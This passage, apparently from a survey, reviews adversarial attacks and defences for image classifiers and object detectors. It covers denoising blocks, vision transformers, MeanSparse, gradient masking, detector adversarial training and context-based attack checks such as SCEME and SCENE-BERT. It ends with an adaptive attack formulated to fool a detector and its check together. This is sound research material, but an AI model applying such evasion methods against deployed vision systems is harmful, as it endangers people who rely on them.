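Here xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, d is the number of channels, θ and φ are learned linear maps, and C is the sum of the weights. Positions with similar features get larger weights. Attention layers in transformers do the same calculation.

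Suppose a map has four positions and two channels, every position holds (2, 0), and θ and φ leave their input unchanged. An attack raises the second channel to 1 at one position. The filter lowers that value to 0.40 but raises the same channel from 0 to 0.25 at each of the other three positions. If the attack raises the second channel to 1 at all four positions, the average is also 1 and the filter removes nothing. An attacker who knows about the block can therefore look for noise that survives the averaging, so Xie and colleagues used adversarial training on the whole network, including the blocks.

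The block passes the average through a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features. Because the average covers the whole picture, features in one corner can affect those in another. But the weights reflect only how similar the features are, and nothing in the block tests whether the objects belong together.

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage, and trained the network on ImageNet against 30-step PGD with a budget of 16. The table compares this network with a plain ResNet-152 trained the same way.

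| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

These figures are not comparable with RobustBench scores because the attacks targeted a random wrong label, which is usually harder than causing just any error. The blocks raised accuracy by about three points in every test, including the one with no attack. They may therefore help the network learn from adversarial training in general, rather than specifically filter out adversarial noise.

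Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no filter did worse under white-box attack than blocks with any of the filters tested, even a plain 3×3 average. The filter wasn't enough by itself. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the original features the network failed to train.

The blocks also helped against transferred attacks. In a test with a budget of 32, an image counted as correct only if the network withstood each of the five best attacks from a 2017 competition. The plain network scored 43.1%, the one with four blocks 46.4%, and one with a block after every residual unit 49.5%.

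The paper's 55.7% is about twice the previous best of 27.9%, but a plain ResNet-101 with the new training setup already reached 49.7%. Most of the 28-point improvement came from the training and the choice of base network, and about three points came from the blocks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. Researchers have debated whether this makes it more robust than a convolutional network. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers were not inherently more robust than convolutional networks given the same training.

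In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran a more detailed comparison with a budget of 4. They compared a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, with a transformer, ViT-S, that has a similar number of parameters and needs a similar amount of computation. They improved the training in stages and tested two versions of the stem, the network's first layers. The standard patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while the convolutional stem shrinks it gradually through several small, overlapping filters. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

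| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 passes through the data | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained model | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy distortion and mixing of training images | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Extend to 300 passes | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

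The convolutional network finished ahead of the transformer by 4.6 points with the patch stem, but by only 1.4 with the convolutional stem. In the second row, the transformer with the convolutional stem leads by 2.1 points, so a study that stopped there would have ranked the transformer first.

The stem helped more against attacks that training had not covered. Under an l2 attack with a budget of 510, twice the range of a pixel value, it raised the accuracy of the fully trained ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4% and that of the ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4%.

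Differences in robustness between transformers also depend on how they are trained. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) compared ViT-B with Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. After basic adversarial training, Swin-B's accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.1 points higher than ViT-B's. The paper's improved method narrowed the gap to 4.0 points because ViT-B gained far more from it.

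Among newer models, the most closely matched pair is ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, two of the classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used in their 2026 study with human participants. Each has just under 200 million parameters and had 300 passes of adversarial training with similar settings. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4, ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% and Swin-L, a transformer, scored 62.3%. The difference is 22 of the 1,000 test images, which is weak evidence that transformers have a general advantage. In the same study, a ViT-B/16 scored 7.5 points higher than a ResNet-101, but the ViT has twice as many parameters and was trained for longer.

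Convolutional networks and transformers are both vulnerable to attacks transferred from a network of the same type. In transfer tests by Awad and colleagues, where the surrogate and victim were both adversarially trained, the victims' average accuracy was 9.02% when both networks were convolutional and 11.95% when both were transformers.

### Removing small variations after training

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify a network after its adversarial training has finished. They argue that small variations around a channel's average value say little about the object in the picture but still give an attacker something to exploit. Their method has three steps:

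1. Freeze the network's parameters and run the training images through it once.
2. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel just before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a layer.
3. From then on, replace any value within ασ of μ by μ itself, and leave all other values unchanged.

The setting α is the same throughout the network and typically lies between 0.2 and 0.35. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every value from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5. An attack that moves a feature from 0.55 to 0.65 then has no effect, but one that moves it from 0.69 to 0.71 has a larger effect than it would without the defence, because the output jumps from 0.50 to 0.71.

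For three leading models, AutoAttack gave these results:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8 | 93.68%, 93.63% | 73.71%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ of 8 | 75.22%, 75.17% | 42.67%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4 | 78.92%, 78.86% | 59.56%, 62.12% |

The operator is flat around the mean, where its zero slope masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They ran two checks on a small CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.2. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 57.37% without the operator and 60.30% with it. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to features inside the flattened range, so that the perturbation acts through features outside it. The network with the operator had 53.56% accuracy under this attack, compared with 51.56% for the original network under ordinary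 PGD.

That adaptive attack still uses the operator's actual slope. The stronger attack reported on RobustBench replaces the slope with an approximation, and it eliminated the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The 2.6-point gain on ImageNet might also disappear under such an attack.

### A design offered without adversarial training

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a network meant to be robust after ordinary training. The first of its two ideas is to give the network four copies of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, all scaled to the same size. Each copy gets random noise, a small shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour. An attacker therefore has to find a perturbation that works at several resolutions.

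The other idea uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. They found that an attack on the final prediction hardly affected the predictions from earlier layers, so an image of a dog that the network labelled "car" still had mostly dog-like features halfway through. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer:

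1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median or the third-highest score across layers, and return the class with the best result.

In this invented example with three layers and the median, an attack has fooled the last layer:

| Layer | Dog | Car | Ship | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted | Ship, adjusted |
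|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Last | 1 | 12 | 0 | −11 | 0 | −9 |
| Combined | mean 2.7 | mean 5.0 | mean −0.3 | median 0 | median −2 | median −2 |

A plain average returns "car" because of one extreme score, while CrossMax returns "dog".

The reported robustness was high for a network with no adversarial training. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a budget of 8, the stacked input alone gave 41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the intermediate layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%. The combination reached 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained model. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 72% has a margin of error of about eight points.

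Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures of the target class. They took this as a sign of robustness, since attacks on adversarially trained networks often do the same.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the publicly released code and found strong gradient masking. As one check, they retrained the final layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack used in the original evaluation found that example only 60% of the time.

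They traced the masking to the random changes to the input and to CrossMax. In the table above, a small change to the last layer's score for "dog" has no effect on the result, so the gradient says nothing about how to push that score further. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on that version, and transferred them to the real defence. They then averaged gradients over random draws (EOT). Each row below adds to the attack in the row before, starting from PGD:

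| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are averages over ten runs on 100 images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognisable perturbations are no proof of robustness.

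The first version of their report put the defence's accuracy near zero because of a bug, which Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160 instead of 8. The table comes from the corrected report, whose new attack code saves the attacked images so that a separate program can test them.

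Fort says a stronger version of the network, using all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, keeps more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack, but he calls the figure preliminary. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the network that an attacked image of a house showed a road and an attacked image of the sea showed a mountain. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. The highest published claims are 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, for networks that also had some adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues could not test those networks because neither the models nor their training code was public.

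### How much the design contributes

When networks receive the same adversarial training, the better-supported gains from design are between one and five points. The denoising blocks added about three. In the fully trained models of Singh and colleagues, the convolutional stem added 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S. Better training of an unchanged network added between 11.5 and 13.7 points for their four designs. It therefore makes sense for a developer who already uses adversarial training to improve the training before redesigning the network, although the convolutional stem adds little overhead and helps more against l2 attacks.

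Hardened architectures add little robustness without adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 49.09% to 52.06% at a perturbation budget of 1, but at a budget of 8 accuracy was 0.0% with or without it. At that larger budget, the multi-resolution network keeps about 11%, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues tested their blocks without adversarial training only on clean images. The blocks changed ResNet-152's accuracy by less than 0.2 points and raised the smaller ResNet-50's by 0.7 points.

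## Adversarially trained object detectors

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can give an object the wrong label, draw the box in the wrong place, miss the object, or report one that isn't there. Adversarial training for detectors keeps the min-max objective but uses a detection loss, which adds up two terms for every object in the image:

L_det = Σᵢ [ L_label(object i) + L_box(object i) ]

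The first term grows as the label gets worse, and the second grows as the box moves away from the true position. Most experiments use two everyday photo datasets, PASCAL VOC with 20 classes and MS-COCO with 80. The scores below are mAP in per cent, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. Perturbation budgets use the l∞ norm unless stated otherwise.

### Two losses that disagree

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two loss terms, one for labels and one for boxes, on the same image. The gradients differed in size and often in direction, so the pixel change that most harms the labels may improve the boxes. Both tasks still depend on the backbone, the large network that extracts features from the image, and an attack on either term damaged both labels and boxes.

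To see why the disagreement matters for training, suppose that for three pixel values the gradient of the label loss is (3, −2, 1) and that of the box loss is (−2, 4, 1). The attacker may move each value up or down by one unit.

| Attack aimed at | Moves | Change in label loss | Change in box loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses added together | +, +, + | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Label loss only | +, −, + | +6 | −5 | +1 |
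| Box loss only | −, +, + | −4 | +7 | +3 |

The combined attack gives the highest total loss, but it raises the label loss only a third as much as an attack on that loss alone. Training only on combined attacks may therefore rarely expose a detector to a strong attack on either task. The conflict is smaller in practice than in these numbers, because real attacks on one task usually harm the other too.

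Zhang and Wang's remedy, which later papers call MTD, builds two attacks and trains on one of them:

1. Move the image to a random point within the budget.
2. From there, take one full-sized step that raises the label loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss.
3. Compute the total detection loss for both perturbed images and keep the image with the higher total.
4. Update the detector to lower the total loss on that image.

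In the example, the method would keep the attack on the boxes. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8, using SSD, an early detector that finds and labels all objects in a single pass. DAG, an attack from other researchers, assigns false labels to the objects and pushes the detector towards those labels.

| Trained on | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
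| Clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Label attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Combined attacks | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| The worse of two attacks (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on combined attacks, the direct equivalent of what works for classifiers, gave the lowest clean score and did worse than MTD under every attack. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports a similar problem with a related training method. Attacking the total loss worked at best about as well as attacking the label loss alone, so the method also builds both attacks and keeps one.

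### Crowded images

The usual detection loss counts every matched box equally, so in an image with many people and one dog, an attack can raise the loss by concentrating on the people and leaving the dog alone. A single object with a very large loss can also dominate. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) changes the loss that guides the training attack. It caps each object's label and box losses, averages the losses within each class, and then averages over the classes in the image. With eight boxes for people and one for a dog, the dog's weight in the loss rises from a ninth to a half.

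The benefit of class-wise training depended on how many classes each image contained. On PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes, it scored 22.4 under a ten-step label attack with a budget of 8, compared with 22.9 for a version with only the cap. On MS-COCO, class-wise training scored 14.2, compared with 10.0 for the cap-only version and 13.0 for a fast version of MTD. Its score on clean MS-COCO images was 23.7, compared with 45.1 for an ordinary SSD.

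Even with class-wise training, some object classes had much less protection than others, which helps an attacker who can choose which object to target. Under an attack that used the class-wise loss, the detector's average score on PASCAL VOC was 19.9, but it scored 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows.

### RobustDet and the size of a step

All these detectors became more robust at the expense of a large drop in accuracy on clean images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attributed this to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they trained a robust detector for a few steps on attacked images, its loss rose on most clean images, and training it on clean images likewise raised its loss on most attacked ones.

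Their design, RobustDet, uses different filters for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, first examines the image and outputs a list of weights π₁ to π_M. The detector then builds each of its adaptive filters as the weighted sum

θ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + … + π_Mθ_M

where θ₁ to θ_M are learned filters. An optional module trains the features so that a second network can reconstruct the clean image from them. On PASCAL VOC, Dong and colleagues reported a clean score of 75.4, only two points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under a label attack with a budget of 8. With the optional module, the score under attack rose to 45.9.

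Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the test with the published code and model. They kept the budget at 8 and changed only the PGD step size, from 8 to 2. RobustDet's score under the label attack fell to 0.7, below an ordinary SSD's 1.3.

If each step is as large as the budget, an attack that starts from the original image can only leave each pixel value unchanged or raise or lower it by 8. Such an attack is easy to recognise. Li and colleagues found that RobustDet's discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and that an attack using several small steps could evade it. The original scores are still cited despite this finding. In August 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) described RobustDet as scoring higher than MTD and class-wise training on both clean and attacked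 images.

### Robust backbones

The same study by Li and colleagues traced much of the weakness of earlier detectors to a step that comes before detection training. Developers normally take a backbone that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then train the whole detector on a smaller set of scenes. Earlier work had used adversarial training only in the second stage. Li and colleagues also used it in the first, with this recipe:

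1. Start from a backbone that has had adversarial training on ImageNet. Several are publicly available.
2. Attach the usual detection layers without changing their design.
3. Train the whole detector with free adversarial training, which takes about as long as ordinary training. Use a learning rate for the backbone ten times lower than for the other layers.

They tested the result with white-box PGD, using 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The table gives the scores on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8, for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

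| Backbone before detection training | Detection training | Clean | Label attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Ordinary | Class-wise | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Robust | Adversarial, total loss | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Robust | MTD | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
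| Robust | Class-wise | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

The robust backbone added about 13 points under the label attack and 10 to 11 on clean images. The choice of training loss, the subject of two earlier papers, made almost no difference. The two gradients may still conflict, but handling the conflict no longer measurably helped. The training set-up could explain the change, since Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from detectors that were already trained.

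Detection training can also reduce the backbone's initial robustness. The score under the label attack fell from 32.2 to 21.2 when the backbone learned at the same rate as the other layers under the recipe's optimiser, and to 30.0 when the backbone was frozen. With an ordinary backbone, robustness levelled off far below the recipe's, even with ten times as many passes through the data.

On MS-COCO, Li and colleagues used a budget of 4 and three kinds of detector, including FCOS, which predicts boxes directly at each position in the image, and DN-DETR, a detection transformer. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under the label attack.

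| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2, 0.1 | 41.2, 18.6 | 49.3, 25.5 | 55.4, 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9, 1.4 | 35.6, 17.7 | 46.6, 25.2 | 53.8, 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9, 0.2 | 44.8, 18.4 | 49.1, 27.7 | 52.0, 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detectors scored within 2.5 points of one another under attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with the more robust ConvNeXt-T added 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues then moved computation from the detection layers to the backbone, which raised the scores under attack to between 32.8 and 33.3 without slowing the detectors.

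They suggest that adversarial noise grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. To check this, they split an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of parameters and adversarially trained only one of them. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4, compared with 9.9% for the later half.

Even the best of these detectors are far from reliable under attack. Faster R-CNN with the robust ConvNeXt-T keeps 58% of its clean score on MS-COCO. The ResNet-50 version keeps 46% on PASCAL VOC, where the attack budget is twice as large. Detection under attack is worst for small objects. On a stricter measure that averages over several overlap thresholds, the three attacked ResNet-50 detectors scored 5 to 7 on small objects and 22 to 27 on large ones.

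### Detection transformers

A detection transformer uses attention to combine information from the whole image and returns a set of objects directly. Using distant parts of the scene could make it either more robust or easier to mislead. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR, the original design, on MS-COCO and on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. None had adversarial training. All were highly vulnerable even to the basic one-step attack, much like convolutional detectors. The budgets for that attack were 0.03 and 0.05, or about 8 and 13 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks also visibly changed the attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the image.

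Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the victim's loss of precision by the surrogate's. If an attack lowers the surrogate's precision by 40 points and the victim's by 10, the rate is 0.25. Transfer was high between versions of DETR and limited from DETR to Faster R-CNN. All four DETR versions use closely related ResNet backbones, which may partly explain the high transfer between them. Li and colleagues tested transfer between adversarially trained detectors and found that attacks transferred more easily between different detection layers on the same backbone than between different backbones. An attacker who can't query the victim therefore gains more from guessing its backbone than its type of detector.

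Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack on the predictions that DETR makes at both its intermediate and final layers. Li and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained DN-DETR against this attack, so its score of 32.0 may be somewhat too high.

### Newer detectors and benchmarks

Detectors have no long-running leaderboard like RobustBench, and their scores are hard to compare because attack settings differ. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) partly addresses this with a common program for testing detectors on MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC and LVIS. It covers FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack under several norms, as well as natural image corruptions, and stores the results for others to look up. The 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues measures attacks on classifiers and reviews detection only briefly.

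In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) tried to make a detector robust through its design. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if changing its input by d changes its output by at most L times d, both measured in the l2 norm. The constants of successive layers multiply, so three layers that can each double a perturbation can together make it up to eight times larger. LipSSD restricts almost every layer of SSD to a constant of 1. The layers that position the boxes are unrestricted, and the detector has no robustness certificate.

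On PASCAL VOC, combining this design with adversarial training raised mAP by up to 15 points over an adversarially trained SSD, under attacks not used in training. The attack budgets were small compared with those above. One example uses an l2 budget of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 by 300 pixel image, the usual input size for SSD, this budget changes each colour value by about 1 out of 255. An l∞ budget of 8 out of 255 allows an l2 change of about 16 on the same image.

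The restricted layers cannot start from ordinary pre-trained weights, which Lébé and colleagues acknowledge may lower clean accuracy. This also makes the design hard to combine with Li and colleagues' recipe, because someone would first have to train a restricted backbone adversarially on ImageNet. The design can't yet be used in detection transformers, since researchers don't know how to restrict attention layers well.

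### The missing test against consistent false labels

None of the attacks listed in these studies uses an attack plan, which is a list of false labels chosen to fit together. The published scores therefore don't measure how well an adversarially trained detector resists an attacker who tries to make it mislabel several objects consistently.

DAG comes closest to an attack that uses scene context, because it sets false labels for the objects, but it doesn't require those labels to make sense together. Its results also vary widely between papers. An ordinary SSD scored 0.3 under DAG in Zhang and Wang's test and 29.1 in Chen and colleagues' test, with the same dataset and the same general design. Chen and colleagues' class-wise detector scored 50.3 under DAG and 51.3 on clean images, which suggests that their version of the attack was weak. LipSSD's tests include a targeted mislabelling attack,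 but it doesn't require the labels to make sense together either.

Another near miss is *SABER* (2025), which places an adversarial object in driving scenes to mislead a 3D detector. The detector's scores fell substantially even after adversarial training with a budget of 8. However, that training made only two passes through the data, a tenth of which was attacked images, and the attack adds a visible object instead of relabelling existing ones.

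The existing scores are a poor substitute for a direct test. Li and colleagues found that their attacks mainly made detectors miss objects or report objects in the background, while an attack plan requires the objects to still be detected, but under new labels, which is harder than causing arbitrary errors. But an attacker who cares about only two or three objects can concentrate the whole perturbation on them, and may do better than an attack on the entire image. mAP can't distinguish missed objects from relabelled ones, because it penalises a missing bus and a bus labelled as a boat in much the same way.

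The detectors of Li and colleagues would suit a direct test, since their code and trained models are public. An experimenter could take MS-COCO scenes with at least three objects, choose one as the victim object, and run PGD with the same budget and number of steps towards three lists of labels:

- a false label for the victim object only
- the same false label, with the other objects relabelled to fit it
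- the same false label, with the other objects relabelled so that they clash with it

The second and third lists should change the same number of objects and use equally difficult labels overall. Otherwise a difference in results could come from the labels, because changing a dog's label to "cat" takes less noise than changing it to "bus". The experimenter would run all three attacks on three detectors: an ordinary one, one with adversarial training on an ordinary backbone, and one with a robust backbone. Each attack would use the training budget of 4 and larger budgets of 8 and 16, both with full knowledge of the model and with a single transferred image.

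For each attack, the experimenter would record whether the victim object received the false label and whether the full list then passed a co-occurrence check. If 60 of 200 attacks fool the detector and 45 of those pass, the fooling rate is 30%, the bypass rate is 75%, and the joint success rate is 22.5%. If attacks with fitting labels fooled the detector more often than attacks with clashing ones, that would mean the detector's own use of context helps the attacker. If that difference were as large in the robust detectors as in the ordinary one, adversarial training would have made the noise less effective without reducing the advantage from context.

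## Checks on whether a scene makes sense, and an attack built to pass them

An attacker who changes one label usually leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so the false label can look out of place. *Connecting the Dots* gives the example of a stop sign with stickers that make a detector report a speed limit sign. The stop line and zebra crossing are still there, and speed limit signs seldom stand next to them. A defender can train a model on what normally surrounds each class of object and raise an alarm when the surroundings don't fit the label. The co-occurrence check does this with a table of label pairs. Learned checks use much more information and are the strongest argument for using context as a defence.

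### A profile for every region

SCEME, the system in *Connecting the Dots*, builds on the object detector Faster R-CNN. It links each region the detector proposes to every other region and to a node for the whole scene. The links cover four relations: between regions on the same object, between different objects, between an object and the background, and between an object and the scene.

Each region starts with a list of features, r. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, merges r with features from the other regions, and a second GRU merges r with features of the whole scene. Each GRU computes two lists of gate values. The update gate γu controls how much of the region's own features to keep, and the reset gate γr controls how much of them to use when taking in the new information. The region's context profile joins the five lists:

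x = [ r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2 ]

The gate values record how the surroundings changed the region's features. During training, SCEME also randomly drops parts of r, which forces the network to rely more on context.

SCEME then checks each profile with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from it. SCEME trains one auto-encoder per class, plus one for the background, on profiles from clean images. Suppose a profile had only two numbers, and for boats the second was always twice the first. A boat auto-encoder with a one-number code could rebuild (1, 2) or (3, 6) perfectly. Given a horse's profile, (3, 1), it would return the nearest point that fits the boat pattern, (1, 2), with a total error of 3. If an attack makes the detector label the horse a boat, SCEME gives the horse's profile to the boat auto-encoder and flags the attack because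 the error is high.

### How well SCEME detects ordinary attacks

*Connecting the Dots* tested three kinds of attack, each with digital noise and with simulated stickers. A mislabelling attack makes the detector give an object the wrong label, a hiding attack makes it miss an object, and an appearing attack makes it report a nonexistent object in the background. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but did not try to evade the check, and they altered only the attacked region.

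The scores are ROC-AUC values. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The context-agnostic method in the comparison is feature squeezing, adapted to work on regions. These are the results on MS-COCO:

| Attack | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region features only | SCEME, full profile |
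|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mislabelling | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Noise, hiding | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Noise, appearing | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Stickers, mislabelling | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Stickers, hiding | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Stickers, appearing | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

On PASCAL VOC, SCEME scored between 0.869 and 0.981, and nine of its twelve scores were above 0.95. A simpler baseline using co-occurrence statistics scored between 0.546 and 0.810 on mislabelling. It couldn't detect the other two kinds of attack because it had no statistics for the background.

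Most of SCEME's lead over feature squeezing comes from the region features rather than the explicit links between regions. Region features alone give high scores because the features of a horse mislabelled as a boat don't match what the boat auto-encoder has learned. The region features also reflect the detector's implicit use of context. Adding the gate values raised the scores by 0.005 to 0.076 across the two datasets.

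The explicit links help more when false alarms have to be rare. In a test on 1,000 attacked stop signs, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per region, the full profile caught 54% of the attacks, region features alone caught 33%, and feature squeezing caught none. At a rate of 10%, they caught 93%, 91% and 8%. Even 0.1% may be too high, because Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions in each image. With 200 regions and independent errors, about 18% of clean images would trigger at least one false alarm. Errors in overlapping regions are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

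### A language model for lists of objects

SCEME needs the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it can't protect YOLO, and changing the detector means retraining it. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* avoids this by checking only the detector's output. Its system, SCENE-BERT, turns the output into a sentence in an artificial language. Each word combines an object's class with its position in a 3 by 3 grid, so the 80 classes of MS-COCO give 720 possible words.

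SCENE-BERT is a small version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on the true labels of ordinary photographs. The training hides some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. It checks a new image as follows:

1. Hide one word of the sentence.
2. Record how much confidence the model gives to that word, based on the others.
3. Repeat this for every word, and take the lowest confidence as the score of the image.
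4. Raise an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

For example, suppose the detector reports a bus, a traffic light and a person, and the model's confidences are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.41. The score is the lowest of these, 0.22. If an attack makes the detector report a toothbrush instead of the traffic light, the confidences might become 0.12, 0.001 and 0.35, which lowers the score to 0.001. The confidence for the bus also falls, because the toothbrush is now part of its context. Unlike the co-occurrence matrix, the model can use the whole list of objects.

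The tests used images with at least two objects, and the attacks perturbed the whole image with a budget of 10. Again, the attackers did not try to evade the check. The table gives the ROC-AUC per image with Faster R-CNN as the detector.

| Dataset | Check | Mislabelling | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
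| PASCAL VOC | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MS-COCO | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| MS-COCO | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT's scores with YOLO were within 0.03 of these. Position also helps. Without the grid cells, the check's score for mislabelling on PASCAL VOC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and its score for hiding from 0.74 to 0.63.

SCENE-BERT is clearly weakest against hiding attacks on MS-COCO, where its score is close to guessing. Photographs in that dataset contain 7.7 objects on average, and a crowded scene usually still makes sense when one disappears. SCENE-BERT also misses false labels that fit the scene, such as a bus reported as a car. Its designers argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving car would avoid hitting either vehicle. That is reasonable for a bus and a car, but a street with one pedestrian removed is just as plausible,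 and failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal.

### Fooling the detector and the check together

The research group at the University of California, Riverside that developed both checks also set out to defeat them. UC Riverside's *Adversarial Machine Vision* summarises the group's work, including its move from using context to detect attacks to using context to design them. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) targeted SCEME with what they believed was the first adaptive attack on a context check for object detectors.

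The attacker has two aims: the detector must return the false label, and every region's profile must have a low reconstruction error. As a single problem, this is

minimise over δ: L_label(x + δ) + α · Σᵢ L_rec( fᵢ , A_cᵢ(fᵢ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, fᵢ is the profile of region i in the perturbed image, and cᵢ is its predicted class. A_cᵢ is the auto-encoder for that class, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

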